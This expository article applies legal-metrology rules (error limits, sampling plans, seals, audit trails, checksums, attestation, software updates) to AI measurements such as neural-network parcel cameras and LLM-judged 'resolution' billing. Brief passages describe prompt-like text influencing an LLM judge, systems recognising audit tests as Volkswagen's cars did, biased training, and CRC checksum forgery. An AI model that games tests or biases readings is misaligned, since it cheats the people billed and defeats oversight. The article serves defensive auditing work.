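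Depending on the rules, a poor reference can narrow the error limit or widen it. When a laboratory can't reduce its uncertainty, *U*, to a fifth of the limit for a type test, WELMEC lets it agree with the manufacturer to use a reduced limit of 6/5 of the normal one minus *U*. For a 2% limit and an uncertainty of 0.6%, that gives 1.8%. US rules for field tests can widen the limit instead. Since 2023, the general code in NIST's *Handbook 44* (2026) has set the limit at 2/3 of the normal one plus *U* when the inspector uses a "Type 2 transfer standard" instead of a basic reference standard. If *U* were 0.05 litres, a pump with a normal limit of 0.10 litres would be allowed an error of 0.117 litres.

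Adel, Bilson and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology*, review work at the UK's National Physical Laboratory that treats a learned model as a measurement model, the function that turns input data into a value for the quantity being measured. They argue that the model's uncertainty, which adds to that of the input data, is often larger than it would be for an equation based on physics, and that a measurement reported without its uncertainty is incomplete.

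One of their examples is a thermocouple, a temperature sensor that drifts when exposed to high temperatures. The laboratory's version contains a small metal ingot with a known melting point. A learned model detects when the ingot starts to melt, a job people used to do by eye, and gives an uncertainty for its answer. The sensor is then recalibrated against the known melting point. This instrument has two advantages over the parcel camera. Its model has only a few parameters, each with a meaning that an engineer can interpret, and it carries its own reference value.

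Repeating a measurement won't reveal all of the camera's uncertainty. The camera might measure a shiny bag ten times and give 430 mm each time, although the bag is 405 mm long. OIML makes the general point that scatter between repeated readings is only part of the uncertainty, because some errors are the same every time.

The camera could instead report an interval with each reading, perhaps 404 ± 3 mm for a box and 430 ± 30 mm for a bag, and the carrier could measure by hand whenever the interval was too wide. An examiner would have to test the intervals as well as the readings. If the manufacturer states them at 95%, the hand-measured length should fall inside the interval for about 950 of 1,000 randomly chosen parcels. The examiner should make the same check for bags alone, since overly wide intervals for boxes could offset overly narrow ones for bags in the overall count.

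### Meters that always err in their owner's favour

Suppose every water meter in a city reads 1.9% high, which is within the 2% limit. A household that uses 100 cubic metres a year pays for 101.9. At €4 per cubic metre, that is an extra €7.60, which few people would notice. Across 500,000 households, though, the supplier collects €3.8 million a year for water it never delivered. (The prices and quantities are invented.)

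For this reason, under the directive a water meter must not "exploit the MPE or systematically favour any party", where MPE is the maximum permissible error. The manufacturer may use this tolerance for unavoidable errors, but may not aim for an error within it.

WELMEC applies the ban through a numerical test. If an adjustable water meter's errors have the same sign over the whole measuring range, it passes verification only if they are all within half the limit. This would stop the meters that read 1.9% high, but meters that read 0.9% high would still pass, and the supplier would still collect €1.8 million. The test wouldn't apply to a meter that read 1.9% high at the flow rates households use most and 0.1% low at a rare one, because its errors would have different signs. Such a meter would still break the general ban, and WELMEC also expects manufacturers to adjust meters as close to zero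 error as the design allows.

US rules apply to the instruments in one place of business as a group. Under the general code, equipment is badly maintained if its errors are "predominantly" in the owner's favour, and anyone who adjusts an instrument must bring its error as close to zero as practicable. The Illinois General Assembly's *Section 600.770 Maintenance of Equipment* (2008) defines "predominantly" for fuel pumps. A station breaks the rule if most of its pumps err in its favour and the average error exceeds half the limit for pumps in use. It also breaks the rule if the average error for any single grade of fuel exceeds half that limit.

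If a station's twelve pumps each give 0.06 litres too little on a 20-litre test, each pump passes but the station fails, because the shortfall exceeds 0.05 litres, half the limit. If each pump gave 0.04 litres too little, the station would comply with the Illinois definition, but on yearly sales of five million litres it would keep about 10,000 litres that its customers had paid for.

A manufacturer can easily build this kind of bias into a learned model. In training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce a penalty for errors. If the manufacturer of the parcel camera sets the penalty for underestimating a length at three times the penalty for overestimating it, the camera will tend to overestimate, and every reading may still be within the limit. An examiner who sees only the finished camera can't tell how it was trained, but can measure its average error. If individual errors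 vary with a standard deviation of 4 mm, the examiner can estimate the average to within about 0.8 mm from a random sample of 100 parcels, which is precise enough to detect a bias of 2 mm. A rule for such cameras should therefore limit the average error as well as each individual error.

### Passing a production lot on a sample

Under the European Union's directive, a manufacturer can choose to have a random sample from each production lot tested instead of every instrument. It must then make each lot homogeneous, so that the sample represents the rest. If a lot passes, the notified body approves every instrument in it except those that failed in the sample. If a lot fails, the notified body must keep it off the market. If lots fail often, the notified body may suspend sampling.

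The directive sets two criteria for the sampling system:

- a level of quality that corresponds to a 95% probability of acceptance, with "a non-conformity of less than 1 %"
- a limit quality that corresponds to a 5% probability of acceptance, with a non-conformity of less than 7%

The simplest plan accepts a lot only if no instrument in the sample fails. If a share *p* of a large lot is defective and the sample has *n* instruments, then

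probability of acceptance = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

To meet the second criterion, 0.93ⁿ must be no more than 0.05. It is 0.051 for 41 instruments and 0.047 for 42, so the plan needs 42. But a lot with 1% defects then passes with a probability of only 0.99⁴², or 0.656, so the plan rejects about one such lot in three. A smaller sample would reject fewer of these lots, but a zero-failure plan could test no more than five instruments if it had to accept them 95% of the time, and it would then pass a lot with 7% defects 70% of the time.

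A larger sample that allows a few failures separates good lots from bad ones better than a smaller sample that allows fewer. *Hypothesis-based acceptance sampling for modules F and F1* (Klauenberg, Müller and Elster, 2021) compares four plans for very large lots. All four accept a lot with 7% defects just under 5% of the time.

| Sample size | Failures allowed | How often a lot with 1% defects is rejected |
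|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0 | 34.4% |
| 66 | 1 | 14.1% |
| 88 | 2 | 5.9% |
| 109 | 3 | 2.4% |

The first three plans are acceptable under WELMEC's reading of the directive, which Klauenberg and colleagues think is wrong. WELMEC takes the 95% in the first criterion as a ceiling, so a plan has to reject a lot with 1% defects at least 5% of the time, with no upper limit on how often. The reading also gives odd results for small lots. Under a scheme that Müller had earlier derived from it, a lot of fewer than 11 instruments can't pass under any plan, even if the notified body tests every one. If the body tests all 100 instruments in a lot and finds one defect, that plan is also inadmissible, even though the defect rate is then known to be exactly 1%.

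Klauenberg and colleagues propose new wording under which a lot with at most 1% defective instruments has at least a 95% chance of acceptance, and a lot with 7% or more has at most a 5% chance. The plan with 109 instruments is the smallest that meets both conditions for very large lots. For lots of 100 to 199 instruments, a sample of 58 with one failure allowed meets them. They also question whether one 7% limit suits every kind of instrument, since errors in a nuclear power plant's meters could do more harm than errors in the size of drinking cups.

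The case for clearer wording is strong. The claim that consumers keep the same protection is less convincing, because it holds when 7% of instruments are defective but not at lower defect rates. A lot with 3% defects passes the 42-instrument plan 28% of the time and the 109-instrument plan 59% of the time. The burden on careful manufacturers is also lighter than it appears from the table. If only one instrument in a thousand is defective, the 42-instrument plan, which allows no failures, rejects about 4% of lots, and some manufacturers may prefer that to testing 67 more instruments per lot.

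### Copies of one model

This arithmetic assumes that testing another instrument provides new evidence. With mechanical meters it does, because each has its own bearings and its own adjustment. A thousand parcel cameras of the same model also differ in their lenses and mountings, but they all run the same network with the same weights. For a given parcel under given conditions,

error = part due to the shared weights + part due to the individual camera

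Suppose the model's weights cause an error of 9 mm on shiny bags, and individual cameras vary around that with a standard deviation of 2 mm. Testing one camera gives an estimate of the 9 mm error to within about 4 mm, and averaging the results from 100 cameras narrows this to about 0.4 mm. Testing more cameras does not reduce the error itself. If the notified body tests the cameras only on cardboard boxes, it will not find the error on shiny bags, however many cameras it tests.

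The two kinds of error therefore need different samples. Sampling cameras is still the right way to find a badly fitted lens, but measuring one box with 42 cameras provides very little evidence about the network. To find faults in the network, the notified body has to vary the parcels and the conditions. Even one camera provides a lot of evidence about the network if it measures 42 different parcels.

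To check an AI measurement already in use, an auditor would draw readings at random from a month's bills, across all depots, and have someone measure the parcels again before they leave. The formula for lots still works, with readings in place of instruments. If 42 random readings are all within the limit, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 7% of the month's readings are outside it. That is weak assurance for bills, and to bring the figure below 1%, the auditor needs 299 readings without a failure.

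Random selection matters because similar parcels tend to have similar errors. Three hundred bags from one sender on one morning are weak evidence about the rest of the month. The result also applies only to the month the auditor sampled. If senders switch from boxes to bags in December, a November audit no longer shows how accurate the bills are.

### Auditing a resolution count

Suppose a vendor bills a deployer for 10,000 resolved cases in a month at $1 each. An auditor picks 400 of them at random, has people read the conversations, and finds that 20 were not resolved. The estimated error rate is 20/400, or 5%. For a share *q* in a sample of *n*, the 95% margin is roughly

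1.96 × √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*)

which here is 2.1 percentage points. The deployer has probably paid about $500 too much, and the true figure is likely to be between $290 and $710.

This may be too uncertain for a pass-or-fail decision. If the contract allowed 5% of charges to be wrong, OIML's rule of thumb would limit the margin of error to a third of that, or 1.7 percentage points, which requires sampling about 660 conversations. Limiting it to a fifth, or 1 point, requires about 1,800.

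Reading even 400 conversations at three minutes each takes 20 hours, which at $30 an hour costs $600, more than the likely overcharge. Few deployers would do this every month. But many of the vendor's customers use the same model, so an independent auditor could sample conversations across all of them and split the cost. The resulting estimate would be an average across deployers, so it could be far off for a business with unusual customers or a different definition of success.

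### Judges who make mistakes

So far the calculation treats the people who read the conversations as always right. Two numbers describe how good they are. Sensitivity is the share of wrong charges that they flag as wrong, and specificity is the share of correct charges that they accept as correct. Suppose these are 0.90 and 0.98. If the true share of wrong charges is *t*, the judges will flag

flagged share = 0.90 × *t* + 0.02 × (1 − *t*)

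Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *t* gives

*t* = (0.05 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.88 = 3.4%

The overcharge falls from $500 to about $340. The 400 conversations probably included 14 wrong charges, of which the judges caught 12. The judges also flagged about 8 correct charges.

When most charges are correct, specificity matters far more than sensitivity, because the judges have many more correct charges than wrong ones to misclassify. At a specificity of 0.95, the same 20 flagged cases would be consistent with no wrong charges. With perfect specificity, the estimated share of wrong charges would be 5.6%. A vendor and a deployer who disagreed about the judges' specificity could therefore conclude from the same audit that there was no overcharge or that there was one of $560.

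The judges' accuracy also has to be measured. An auditor could give them conversations whose outcome is known, perhaps because the customers confirmed it later. If specificity is estimated from 200 correctly charged cases, its margin of error is about 1.9 points. This uncertainty widens the margin on the corrected error rate to about 3.2 points, from 2.4 points if the judges' accuracy were known exactly. The corrected rate could then be anywhere from near zero to 6.6%. Past a certain point, checking more of the judges' work improves the audit about as much as reading more bills.

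This problem has no real equivalent for the fuel pump, because the can's uncertainty is usually small compared with the limit. It is also harder to correct than the formula suggests. Judges may struggle with the same conversations as the model, such as those in which the customer politely gives up, and their accuracy on easy examples would then overstate their accuracy on these harder ones. If another language model does the judging, its errors may be correlated with those of the model it checks.

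### Missed resolutions and groups of customers

An audit of billed cases can't find resolutions that the system failed to count, so the auditor also needs a sample of the conversations that the vendor did not bill. If there are 5,000 of these and the auditor estimates from the sample, after correcting for the judges' errors, that 3% were resolved, the system missed about 150. Subtracting these from 340 wrong charges leaves a net overcharge of 190 cases, or $190.

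There are good reasons to limit missed resolutions too, although the deployer loses nothing directly by them. The vendor loses money on them, and the ban on favouring a party to the measurement protects sellers as well as buyers. Missed resolutions can also cancel out wrong charges in the total, so the bill could be correct while the labels mislead a deployer that uses them to decide which problems need more staff. And if the rules limited only wrong charges, a vendor could comply by billing only the clearest successes at a higher price, which would make its count useless for comparison with a competitor's.

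An overall error rate can also hide a much higher rate in one group. Suppose 9,000 of the billed cases were in English, with 3% wrong, and 1,000 were in Portuguese, with 23% wrong. Together they make 500 wrong charges, again 5%. A random sample of 400 would contain only about 40 Portuguese conversations, so the margin on their error rate would be 13 points. The auditor would need 400 from that group alone to reduce the margin to about 4 points.

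Conventional metering partly avoids this problem because each household has its own meter, and each meter has to meet the limit. The limits also apply across the operating range, with a separate figure for very low flow, so good readings at full flow can't offset bad ones at a trickle. A parcel camera serves thousands of senders, and one who ships only shiny bags gets the camera's worst readings every time. Rules for AI measurements could set a limit for every such group, as the directive does for flow rates, and make it wider where measuring is harder. The authority would have to name the groups before the audit, since a vendor that chose them afterwards could merge the Portuguese cases with enough English ones to pass.

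## Identifying the software and making tampering visible

The result of an approval test or audit applies to next month's bills only if the instrument still runs the same software with the same settings. An inspector therefore has to find out which software the instrument runs and whether anyone has changed it since the last check.

### Separating the legally relevant software

A parcel camera's computer usually does more than measure. It may also show statistics to the depot manager, exchange data with the carrier's warehouse system and display menus in five languages. If all of these functions were under legal control, the manufacturer would need a new approval to redesign a statistics screen.

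OIML therefore lets the manufacturer separate the legally relevant modules from the rest of the software. Without such a division, all of the software is legally relevant. WELMEC suggests deciding where a module belongs by following the "measurement chain" from the physical quantity to the displayed value. Everything that contributes to the value, directly or indirectly, is legally relevant. In the camera, this includes the code that fetches and crops the images, the neural network with its weights, the conversion from pixels to millimetres, the rounding, the display, and most of the operating system's core.

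A protective interface separates the legally relevant software from other software. The interface is itself legally relevant. It handles all data going into the legally relevant software and accepts only commands on a fixed list. The warehouse system may send "start a measurement" or "send the last result", and the interface discards anything else. Other software must not delay or block a measurement. It receives the reading only after the instrument has displayed it, so that no other program can intercept the reading, alter it and display its own version first.

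In one of OIML's examples, the manufacturer puts all the legally relevant functions into a single program library. The sensors encrypt their data, and only the library has the key, so another program can request a measurement but can't read or replace the raw data. For higher risks, the legally relevant software and the other software run in separate virtual machines. The administrator's password is on a label inside the sealed housing, so nobody can change this arrangement without breaking the seal.

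The same division would be useful for the resolution count. The legally relevant part is whatever decides that a case counts as resolved and adds up the charges. The agent that answers customers could stay outside that part, so the vendor could improve the agent's answers without changing how resolutions are counted and charged.

The filter relies on telling commands apart from data. A camera's software can recognise "set calibration factor" as a command and refuse it, but a language model that judges conversations receives everything as text. The agent's closing line, "Glad we got that fixed!", is data, yet it may lead the judge to label the conversation "resolved", and a message could also contain an instruction to the judge. The approval file has to list every command with its effect, which nobody can do for all possible texts, so this interface can't meet OIML's requirement in the way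 a camera's can. An examiner could still measure the closing line's influence by adding it to 500 conversations and counting how many labels change.

### Reading the identification

Each software module needs a unique identification, and any modification requires a new one. The instrument displays or prints this identification on command, at start-up or during operation. An inspector at the depot opens the menu described in the certificate and checks whether the identification matches an approved version. OIML intends this check for people affected by a measurement as well as for officials, although a sender rarely gets near the camera.

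At the normal risk level, a version number is enough to identify the software. OIML's example is a flow computer whose version number has three parts, one for the core software that counts pulses, one for the temperature conversion and one for the menu language. At a raised risk level, the software calculates a checksum of its own executable code and displays the checksum, alone or with the version number.

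A version number is a label that a programmer types in, so someone who alters the program can leave the number unchanged. A checksum is calculated from the content of the file. A hash is a kind of checksum designed to resist forgery, and the manufacturer can calculate one over all the weights of the camera's network in a fixed order. Changing even one weight gives a different hash.

Even so, the instrument's own software calculates and displays the value, so a manipulated program could display the approved hash from memory. The new edition of Guide 7.2, WELMEC's *Software Guide* (2026), lists missing, ambiguous and reused identifiers among the attacks manufacturers must guard against. A matching identification is therefore good evidence only if something else prevents people from replacing the program that displays it.

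### Seals, counters, logs and checksums

The oldest protection is a physical seal, such as a wire with a lead tag or a sticker across the housing. Anyone trying to reach a memory chip, a port or a switch has to break the seal. In one of OIML's designs, the menu for changing parameters opens only when a switch is on, and the seal holds the switch in the off position.

An inspector can spot a broken seal at once but can't tell what somebody changed. A seal on the housing also doesn't protect against changes made over a network, unless the instrument blocks them. A technician with a supply of seals can open the camera, change it and seal it again. Between inspections, WELMEC makes the user responsible for periodically checking that hardware seals are intact, but the camera's user is the carrier, which earns more if the camera reads high.

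An event counter does the same job electronically. It goes up by one at each change to a protected parameter, and nobody can reset it. The instrument carries a durable mark of the counter's value at verification. If the marked value is 17 and the display shows 19, protected parameters have been changed twice since verification, and OIML treats the instrument as if its seal were broken. The counter doesn't record what changed, when, or who changed it. A carrier that raises the camera's scale factor in November and restores it in January adds two to the count, the same as a technician who mistypes a setting and corrects it.

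An audit trail would distinguish between them. For each parameter change, OIML requires at least:

- a time stamp
- the identification of the parameter
- its old value and its new value

The log must also record the source of the change, where applicable. Software updates have their own list of required details. Suppose the camera's log shows that the scale factor went from 0.500 to 0.505 millimetres per pixel on 3 November and went back on 9 January. In between, every length was 1% too high and every volume about 3% too high. If charges are proportional to volume and the carrier billed €2 million in that period, senders overpaid by about €59,000. An inspector who arrives in February can work this out from the log, but couldn't do so from a counter or a broken seal alone.

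The log records only changes that the software can register, so it has no entry if a technician lowers the camera's bracket. When the log is full, OIML allows the instrument either to delete the oldest entry or to refuse further changes until someone breaks the seal. Deletion is more convenient, but it lets people erase an entry they want to hide by making many harmless changes afterwards.

Someone also has to read the log. Williams (2008), in *Audit Trail Device Security*, a training item from NIST, stressed that officials needed to learn how to access and use its information. NIST (2026) was still offering a session on the subject.

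When the instrument starts, it checks its software for changes by calculating a checksum of its program code and legally relevant parameters and comparing this with a stored value. It stops if the two differ. An electricity meter may run for years without restarting, so it has to repeat the check at intervals. The method detects damaged memory and crude edits, but it misses changes to the running program between checks and fails if an intruder can also replace the stored value or the comparison code.

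### Why the kind of checksum matters

Many instruments use a checksum called CRC-32, which has about 4.3 billion possible values. Random damage to a file therefore almost never goes unnoticed, but deliberate changes are another matter. If *m* is the original file and *d* is the pattern of bits that somebody flips, then

CRC(*m* ⊕ *d*) = CRC(*m*) ⊕ *L*(*d*)

where ⊕ means flipping bits and *L*(*d*) depends only on which bits they are. A forger makes the desired change, then flips some more bits until *L*(*d*) is zero, and the checksum stays the same. A neural network has plenty of room for this. The last bits of a few dozen weights would do, and they have practically no effect on the readings.

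WELMEC's *Acceptable Solutions* (2026), the new Guide 7.3, accepts CRC-32 where an attacker has limited access, with either a hidden reference value or a secret start value. The secret start value doesn't stop this forgery, because *L*(*d*) is the same for every start value. Where access is unlimited, the guide points to stronger methods, such as a keyed hash (HMAC-SHA-256) or a digital signature. No such shortcut is known for these methods. Calculating a cryptographic hash of a weights file takes seconds at most for a network the size of the camera's, so there is little reason to accept anything weaker for a learned model.

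### Checking from a distance

Remote attestation lets an inspector check the software without visiting. In OIML's example, it works like this:

1. The inspector's computer sends the instrument a random number, called a challenge.
2. The instrument joins the number to its executable code, calculates a checksum of the two together and sends back the result.
3. The inspector's computer compares the result with the answer that the approved code would give.

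The challenge is new each time, so the instrument can't replay an old answer. The instrument also proves its identity by signing a random number with a private key that only it holds.

An instrument with enough memory could still give the right answers while measuring with other software, by keeping an untouched copy of the approved code and calculating them from that. One defence is a security chip that the measuring software can't manipulate. At start-up, the chip checks the signature of the first program to load, that program checks the operating system, and the operating system checks the measuring software. The answer then depends on what the computer actually loaded, but it doesn't reveal later changes in memory. For risk class D, explained below, WELMEC wants such a chip to have an independent security certificate.

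### Handbook 44's three categories

In the United States, Handbook 44 requires security for calibration parameters, which adjust accuracy, and configuration parameters, which select features for a particular commercial use, such as the unit or the size of the smallest step on the display. The form of security depends on how someone could change these settings.

| Category | How somebody can change the settings | What the device needs |
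|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only at the device | A physical seal, or two event counters (one for calibration, one for configuration) |
| 2 | Remotely, but only through hardware on site that controls access | A physical seal or the two event counters on that hardware |
| 3 | Remotely, with no barrier or only a software barrier such as a password | An event logger that records a running count, the parameter, the date and time, and the new value |

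A password doesn't take a device out of category 3, which makes sense because someone who knows the password can use it without leaving a trace. WELMEC's *Examples of Software Examination* (2026) similarly treats a password on a simple instrument as protection only against accidental changes. The example relies instead on a module that filters commands, with an audit trail for the parameters that users may set.

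The logger in category 3 must hold ten records for each sealable parameter, but is not required to hold more than 1,000 in total. A device with 12 such parameters needs room for 120. Someone could push out an old entry by making 120 trivial changes, but this would also raise the running count by 120, and an inspector who had noted the count at the last visit would see the jump. Handbook 44 doesn't require an entry to include the parameter's previous value, so an inspector has to find it in an earlier entry, if that entry still exists.

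A parcel camera that its manufacturer can adjust over the internet would fit category 3. It would be more sensible to treat the network's file of weights as a single sealable parameter, and log the file's hash as the value, than to read the rules literally and count each of, say, 25 million weights as a separate parameter.

### WELMEC's new approach

The European guides changed fundamentally in 2026. The previous edition, WELMEC (2025), listed requirements for particular technologies in lettered extensions, such as T for transmission and S for software separation. An examiner picked the extensions that matched the instrument and checked the requirements for its risk class.

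This was easy to follow, but the wording of each extension limited what it covered. According to WELMEC, extension L covered the long-term storage of measurement data, but not stored software or logs. Extension T covered only measurement data and parameters in transit. Some operating systems were exempt from all of extension O's requirements.

The new guides start by naming six assets that need protection: the software, the parameters, the measurement data, the measurement result, the evidence of an intervention, and the inscriptions on the instrument. Each asset has up to three properties to protect. Integrity means nobody has changed the asset, authenticity means it comes from the right source, and availability means it is there when needed. Every copy of an asset needs protection, so a reading must be protected all the way from the sensor to the computer and on to the display.

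Three core requirements follow from this:

- **R1:** The manufacturer must adequately protect all the assets.
- **R2:** If the protection works by revealing changes, the evidence must contain enough information and stay readable for a reasonable time, and there must be periodic checks. After a forbidden change to software or parameters, the instrument must stop presenting its readings as valid.
- **R3:** If a change is not meant to lead to a new verification, the evidence must include a time stamp and identify what changed.

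WELMEC then lists 13 generic attack vectors, or common ways of interfering with an instrument, including misusing the menus, interrupting start-up, swapping a component, altering data in transmission and stealing a secret key. Six assets and 13 attacks give at most 78 combinations, many of which don't apply to a given instrument. For each one that does, the manufacturer has to name the protection against it and show that the protection is adequate.

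If a manufacturer uses an accepted solution from Guide 7.3, examiners check only the implementation. A manufacturer's own solution still needs a risk assessment, which now follows the method in another of the new guides, WELMEC's *Software Examination by Means of Risk Assessment* (2026). WELMEC's worked examples include one for an instrument with face recognition on its user interface.

Another example is an electric car charging station that shows its reading on the driver's phone. The station can't control the phone, so it first checks the app with a cryptographic handshake. It then encrypts each reading it sends and ends the measurement if the app stops confirming receipt. This is a useful precedent for AI measurements because part of the instrument runs on somebody else's device.

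The strictness of the examination depends on the instrument's risk class. WELMEC defines classes A to F, but A and F are mostly theoretical.

| Risk class | Tools that the protection must withstand | Examination | How closely the software must match the approved type |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Simple ones, such as a text editor | Documents and spot checks | Same documented functions |
| C (the default) | As for B | As for B | Identical legally relevant code |
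| D | Sophisticated ones, such as a debugger | As for B, with additional attack vectors | As for C |
| E | As for D | As for D, plus the source code | As for C |

Class B would be a poor choice for a learned model because it allows the program code to differ from the approved type as long as the functions match the documentation. A manufacturer could retrain the camera's network on new images, and the new version would still fit the description "a neural network that finds the edges of parcels", even with entirely different weights. Its errors on shiny bags might be quite different from those of the approved network. Class C prevents this if the authority treats the weights as part of the software.

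*Resolutions of Session B of the 7th WELMEC e.V Committee Meeting* (Klenovsky, 2026) records that the committee approved the guides at its meeting of 21–23 April 2026. If the changes cause problems in an examination, WELMEC suggests using the 2025 edition instead for 18 months after publication, until at least October 2027. In September 2026, WELMEC (2026) scheduled an online workshop that included a part for beginners. There is little experience yet of how well the new approach works.

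This approach seems better suited to AI than the old lists. R1 covers a system prompt even if nobody writing extension T thought of one, because a prompt is clearly a parameter or part of the software. The weakness is that the examination starts from the manufacturer's own list of assets. WELMEC tells the examiner to check that the list is complete, and for a learned model the examiner must know what can change its output.

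### What to seal besides the weights

A hash of the weights covers less than it might appear to, because other parts of the system can change the reading just as much:

- **The system prompt.** This is the standing instruction that a vendor gives a language model. "Count the case as resolved unless the customer complains" and "count it only if the customer confirms" would produce very different bills from the same weights.
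- **The decision threshold.** Suppose the model gives each conversation a score from 0 to 1, and the vendor bills those above 0.8. If 500 conversations a month score between 0.7 and 0.8, lowering the threshold to 0.7 adds $495 to the bill at 99 cents each. A waiting period works in a similar way, since a shorter one leaves the customer less time to come back.
- **Preprocessing.** In the camera, this includes cropping the image and converting pixels to millimetres. In the resolution count, it determines which messages the model sees. If the software keeps only the first 20 messages, a complaint in the 21st has no effect.
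- **Retrieved documents.** Some systems look up texts, such as a refund policy, and add them to the model's input. If the model judges an answer by comparing it with a help article, an edit to the article can change the count.
- **The price rule.** Suppose the camera measures a parcel as 40.1 × 30.1 × 20.1 cm. Rounding to the nearest centimetre gives 24,000 cubic centimetres, and rounding up gives 26,691, which is 11% more.

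The software environment also belongs on the list. The same weights can give slightly different results with a different numerical library, and a language model's randomness settings affect its answers. OIML already expects a checksum of the legally relevant parts of an operating system's configuration, including its libraries.

Most of these items should stay fixed between approved changes. The manufacturer or vendor could list them with a hash for each, then hash the whole list. An inspector then compares a single value, and if it doesn't match, the list shows which item is different.

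It would be better to record which version of each retrieved document the model used for each decision than to seal the documents, because a business edits its help articles all the time and sealing them would disrupt its normal work. The vendor needs this record as much as the deployer does, because the deployer usually writes the articles and gains from a low count, while the vendor controls the prompt and the threshold and gains from a high one.

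The result also depends on settings outside the computer, including the camera's height above the belt, its lens and the angle of the lights. A physical seal on the bracket costs almost nothing and can reveal tampering that a software hash can't detect.

### When the supplier hosts the model

All of this assumes that an inspector can reach the instrument. The software that counts resolutions usually runs on the vendor's servers or a cloud company's. If the vendor rents the model from an AI developer, it has no file of weights to hash. OIML acknowledges that cloud servers may be in an unknown location and may not be physically accessible to everyone concerned, but its worked examples for the cloud deal with storing readings and don't cover a measuring algorithm that runs there.

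The deployer can ask the vendor which version it runs. The answer is a piece of text that the vendor's own system produces. A hash from the same source is no better, and a challenge doesn't help much, because a server has ample room for an untouched copy of the approved model. That leaves the deployer with a few ways to learn more:

- The vendor can publish the hash of its model and settings when the contract starts. It can't later pass off a different file as the original, but the hash doesn't show which file was running on a given day.
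- The vendor can run the counting software on processors that record what they load and sign the record with a key certified by the chip's manufacturer. The deployer then relies on the chip manufacturer as well as the vendor. The signed record has to cover the prompt, the threshold and the counting code as well as the weights.
- An independent auditor can get access to the servers and to the records of changes. This is closest to what an inspector does at a fuel station, but it works only if the contract or the law gives the auditor a right to enter.
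- The deployer can test the system's behaviour from outside.

For the last of these, the deployer would keep a fixed set of old conversations with their recorded labels and resubmit them each month. With 200 conversations, the formula for sampling a production lot gives a 98% chance of detecting a change that affects 2% of labels, but only a 33% chance for one that affects 0.2%. Language models can label the same conversation differently from one run to the next, so the deployer needs several runs at the start to learn how much variation is normal. The vendor would have to allow such tests. It might also recognise them, as Volkswagen's cars recognised emissions tests, so it is safer to mix the test cases with ordinary traffic.

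This kind of test doesn't prove that the model is the same. That may matter less for billing than it seems, since the deployer mainly cares whether the same conversations still produce the same charges. But the test covers only conversations like those in the set. If all 200 were in English, it would miss a new threshold for cases in Portuguese.

### Why a matching hash doesn't prove accuracy

Under OIML's procedure for verifying an instrument, the inspector checks identity and accuracy separately. The inspector compares the software identification with the certificate and checks the seals and the audit trail. They then take a measurement and compare it with a reference to find out whether the parameters are correct.

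Suppose a forklift knocks the camera's bracket, and the camera drops from 2.00 to 1.98 metres above the belt. Flat objects on the belt now look 1% larger, so a 400 mm edge measures 404 mm. The hash still matches, the event counter hasn't changed and the log is empty. An inspector would find the error in a minute by measuring a reference block.

Software with a matching hash also has the faults of the approved version, such as an error on shiny bags. If the hash doesn't match, the camera is running unapproved software, and nobody knows whether the old test results still apply to it. The mismatch isn't evidence of a wrong reading, because the manufacturer may only have corrected a spelling mistake in a menu.

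The resolution count has no reference block, so an auditor still has to read conversations, however good the evidence of the software's identity is. But that evidence can make the auditor's estimate more precise. If the auditor knows that the counting software and its settings stayed the same for three months, and the conversations were of a similar kind, the auditor can reasonably combine the samples. Three samples of 400 with 5% wrong charges have a margin of error of 1.2 percentage points together, compared with 2.1 points for each one alone. Without that evidence, the auditor couldn't rule out that a change partway through had raised the error rate, which the combined figure would hide.

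## Updating software in an approved instrument

A manufacturer may find a fault in a parcel camera that hundreds of depots already use, or train a network that measures shiny bags better. An authority then has to decide whether the new software is acceptable, and somebody has to decide separately whether each updated camera still measures correctly.

Under OIML D 31, an instrument may use only software versions that conform to the approved type, and the certificate must list them. After a verified update, someone must verify the individual instrument again. A traced update doesn't require this, but the new software still needs approval.

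The saving can be large. Suppose a carrier has 400 cameras and a verifier can check four a day. A verified update would take 100 working days, and for most of that time two depots might charge differently for the same parcel. A traced update could reach all 400 cameras overnight, and so could any fault in it. (The figures are invented.)

Software outside legal control needs no new verification after a change. But a security patch that replaces a legally relevant part of the operating system with a newer version counts as a change to the instrument's configuration, so it has to go through one of the two routes.

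### Verified updates

Once the authority has approved the new version and added it to the certificate, a verified update runs like this:

1. A technician loads the software at the camera, or the manufacturer sends it over a network.
2. Someone breaks a physical or electronic seal, without which the update can't take effect.
3. The camera installs the software, and a person on site checks that the installation worked.
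4. The camera stays out of legal use until a verifier has tested it and the seals are back in place.

A Recommendation or the certificate can make exceptions to the last step. D 31 counts switching to another approved version as a modification and reinstalling the same version as a repair. It lets each country decide whether either one requires a new verification.

OIML recommends using only this route when an update affects parameters that differ between instruments, especially calibration parameters. A laboratory can approve a program for all cameras, but it can't determine the right calibration factor for a camera it hasn't examined.

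### Traced updates

In a traced update, the instrument does most of the work itself:

1. It loads the new software into temporary storage and keeps the old version.
2. It checks integrity, for example by comparing a hash, to make sure nobody has altered the software on the way.
3. It checks the origin. The holder of the certificate, usually the manufacturer, signs the software with a private key, and the instrument checks the signature with a public key it already has.
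4. It installs the software.
5. It records the update in the audit trail.
6. It activates the new version.

If either check fails, the instrument discards the new software. It then keeps using the old version or shuts down its measuring functions, after which it can only resume the download or show an error. The instrument must immediately restore any protection it turned off for the update, whether or not the update succeeded. It must also keep existing log entries and event counter values.

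The log entry has to contain at least:

- whether the update succeeded or failed
- the identification of the installed version
- the identification of the previous version
- the time
- the source of the update, if available

The log must also record failed update attempts, and it must be large enough to cover the time between two successive verifications or inspections. The committee that writes the Recommendation decides what happens if the log still fills up. As with parameter changes, the options are to delete the oldest entry or refuse the update.

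A camera with monthly updates and a verification every two years needs room for 24 log entries if nothing goes wrong. But a camera on a bad connection that retries every hour would fill a 50-entry log in about two days. Refusing updates once the log is full could block an urgent security patch.

National law may also require the consent of the instrument's user or owner. The instrument then needs a way to give consent, such as a button, and the update should not start without it. This protects a carrier from a manufacturer that changes its equipment without asking, but it also lets the carrier refuse a version that fixes an error the carrier benefits from. The carrier could then go on overcharging for shiny bags as long as the certificate still lists the old version. An authority that approves a correction should therefore consider setting a date after which the old version is no longer acceptable.

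### What the automatic checks miss

A valid signature proves that software came from the manufacturer, but the manufacturer may have designed that software to deceive. US prosecutors alleged in January 2017 that Volkswagen had used software updates to install an improved version of its test-detecting switch in cars already on the road, while telling regulators and customers that the updates would improve durability and emissions. An origin check would have accepted those updates because they came from Volkswagen.

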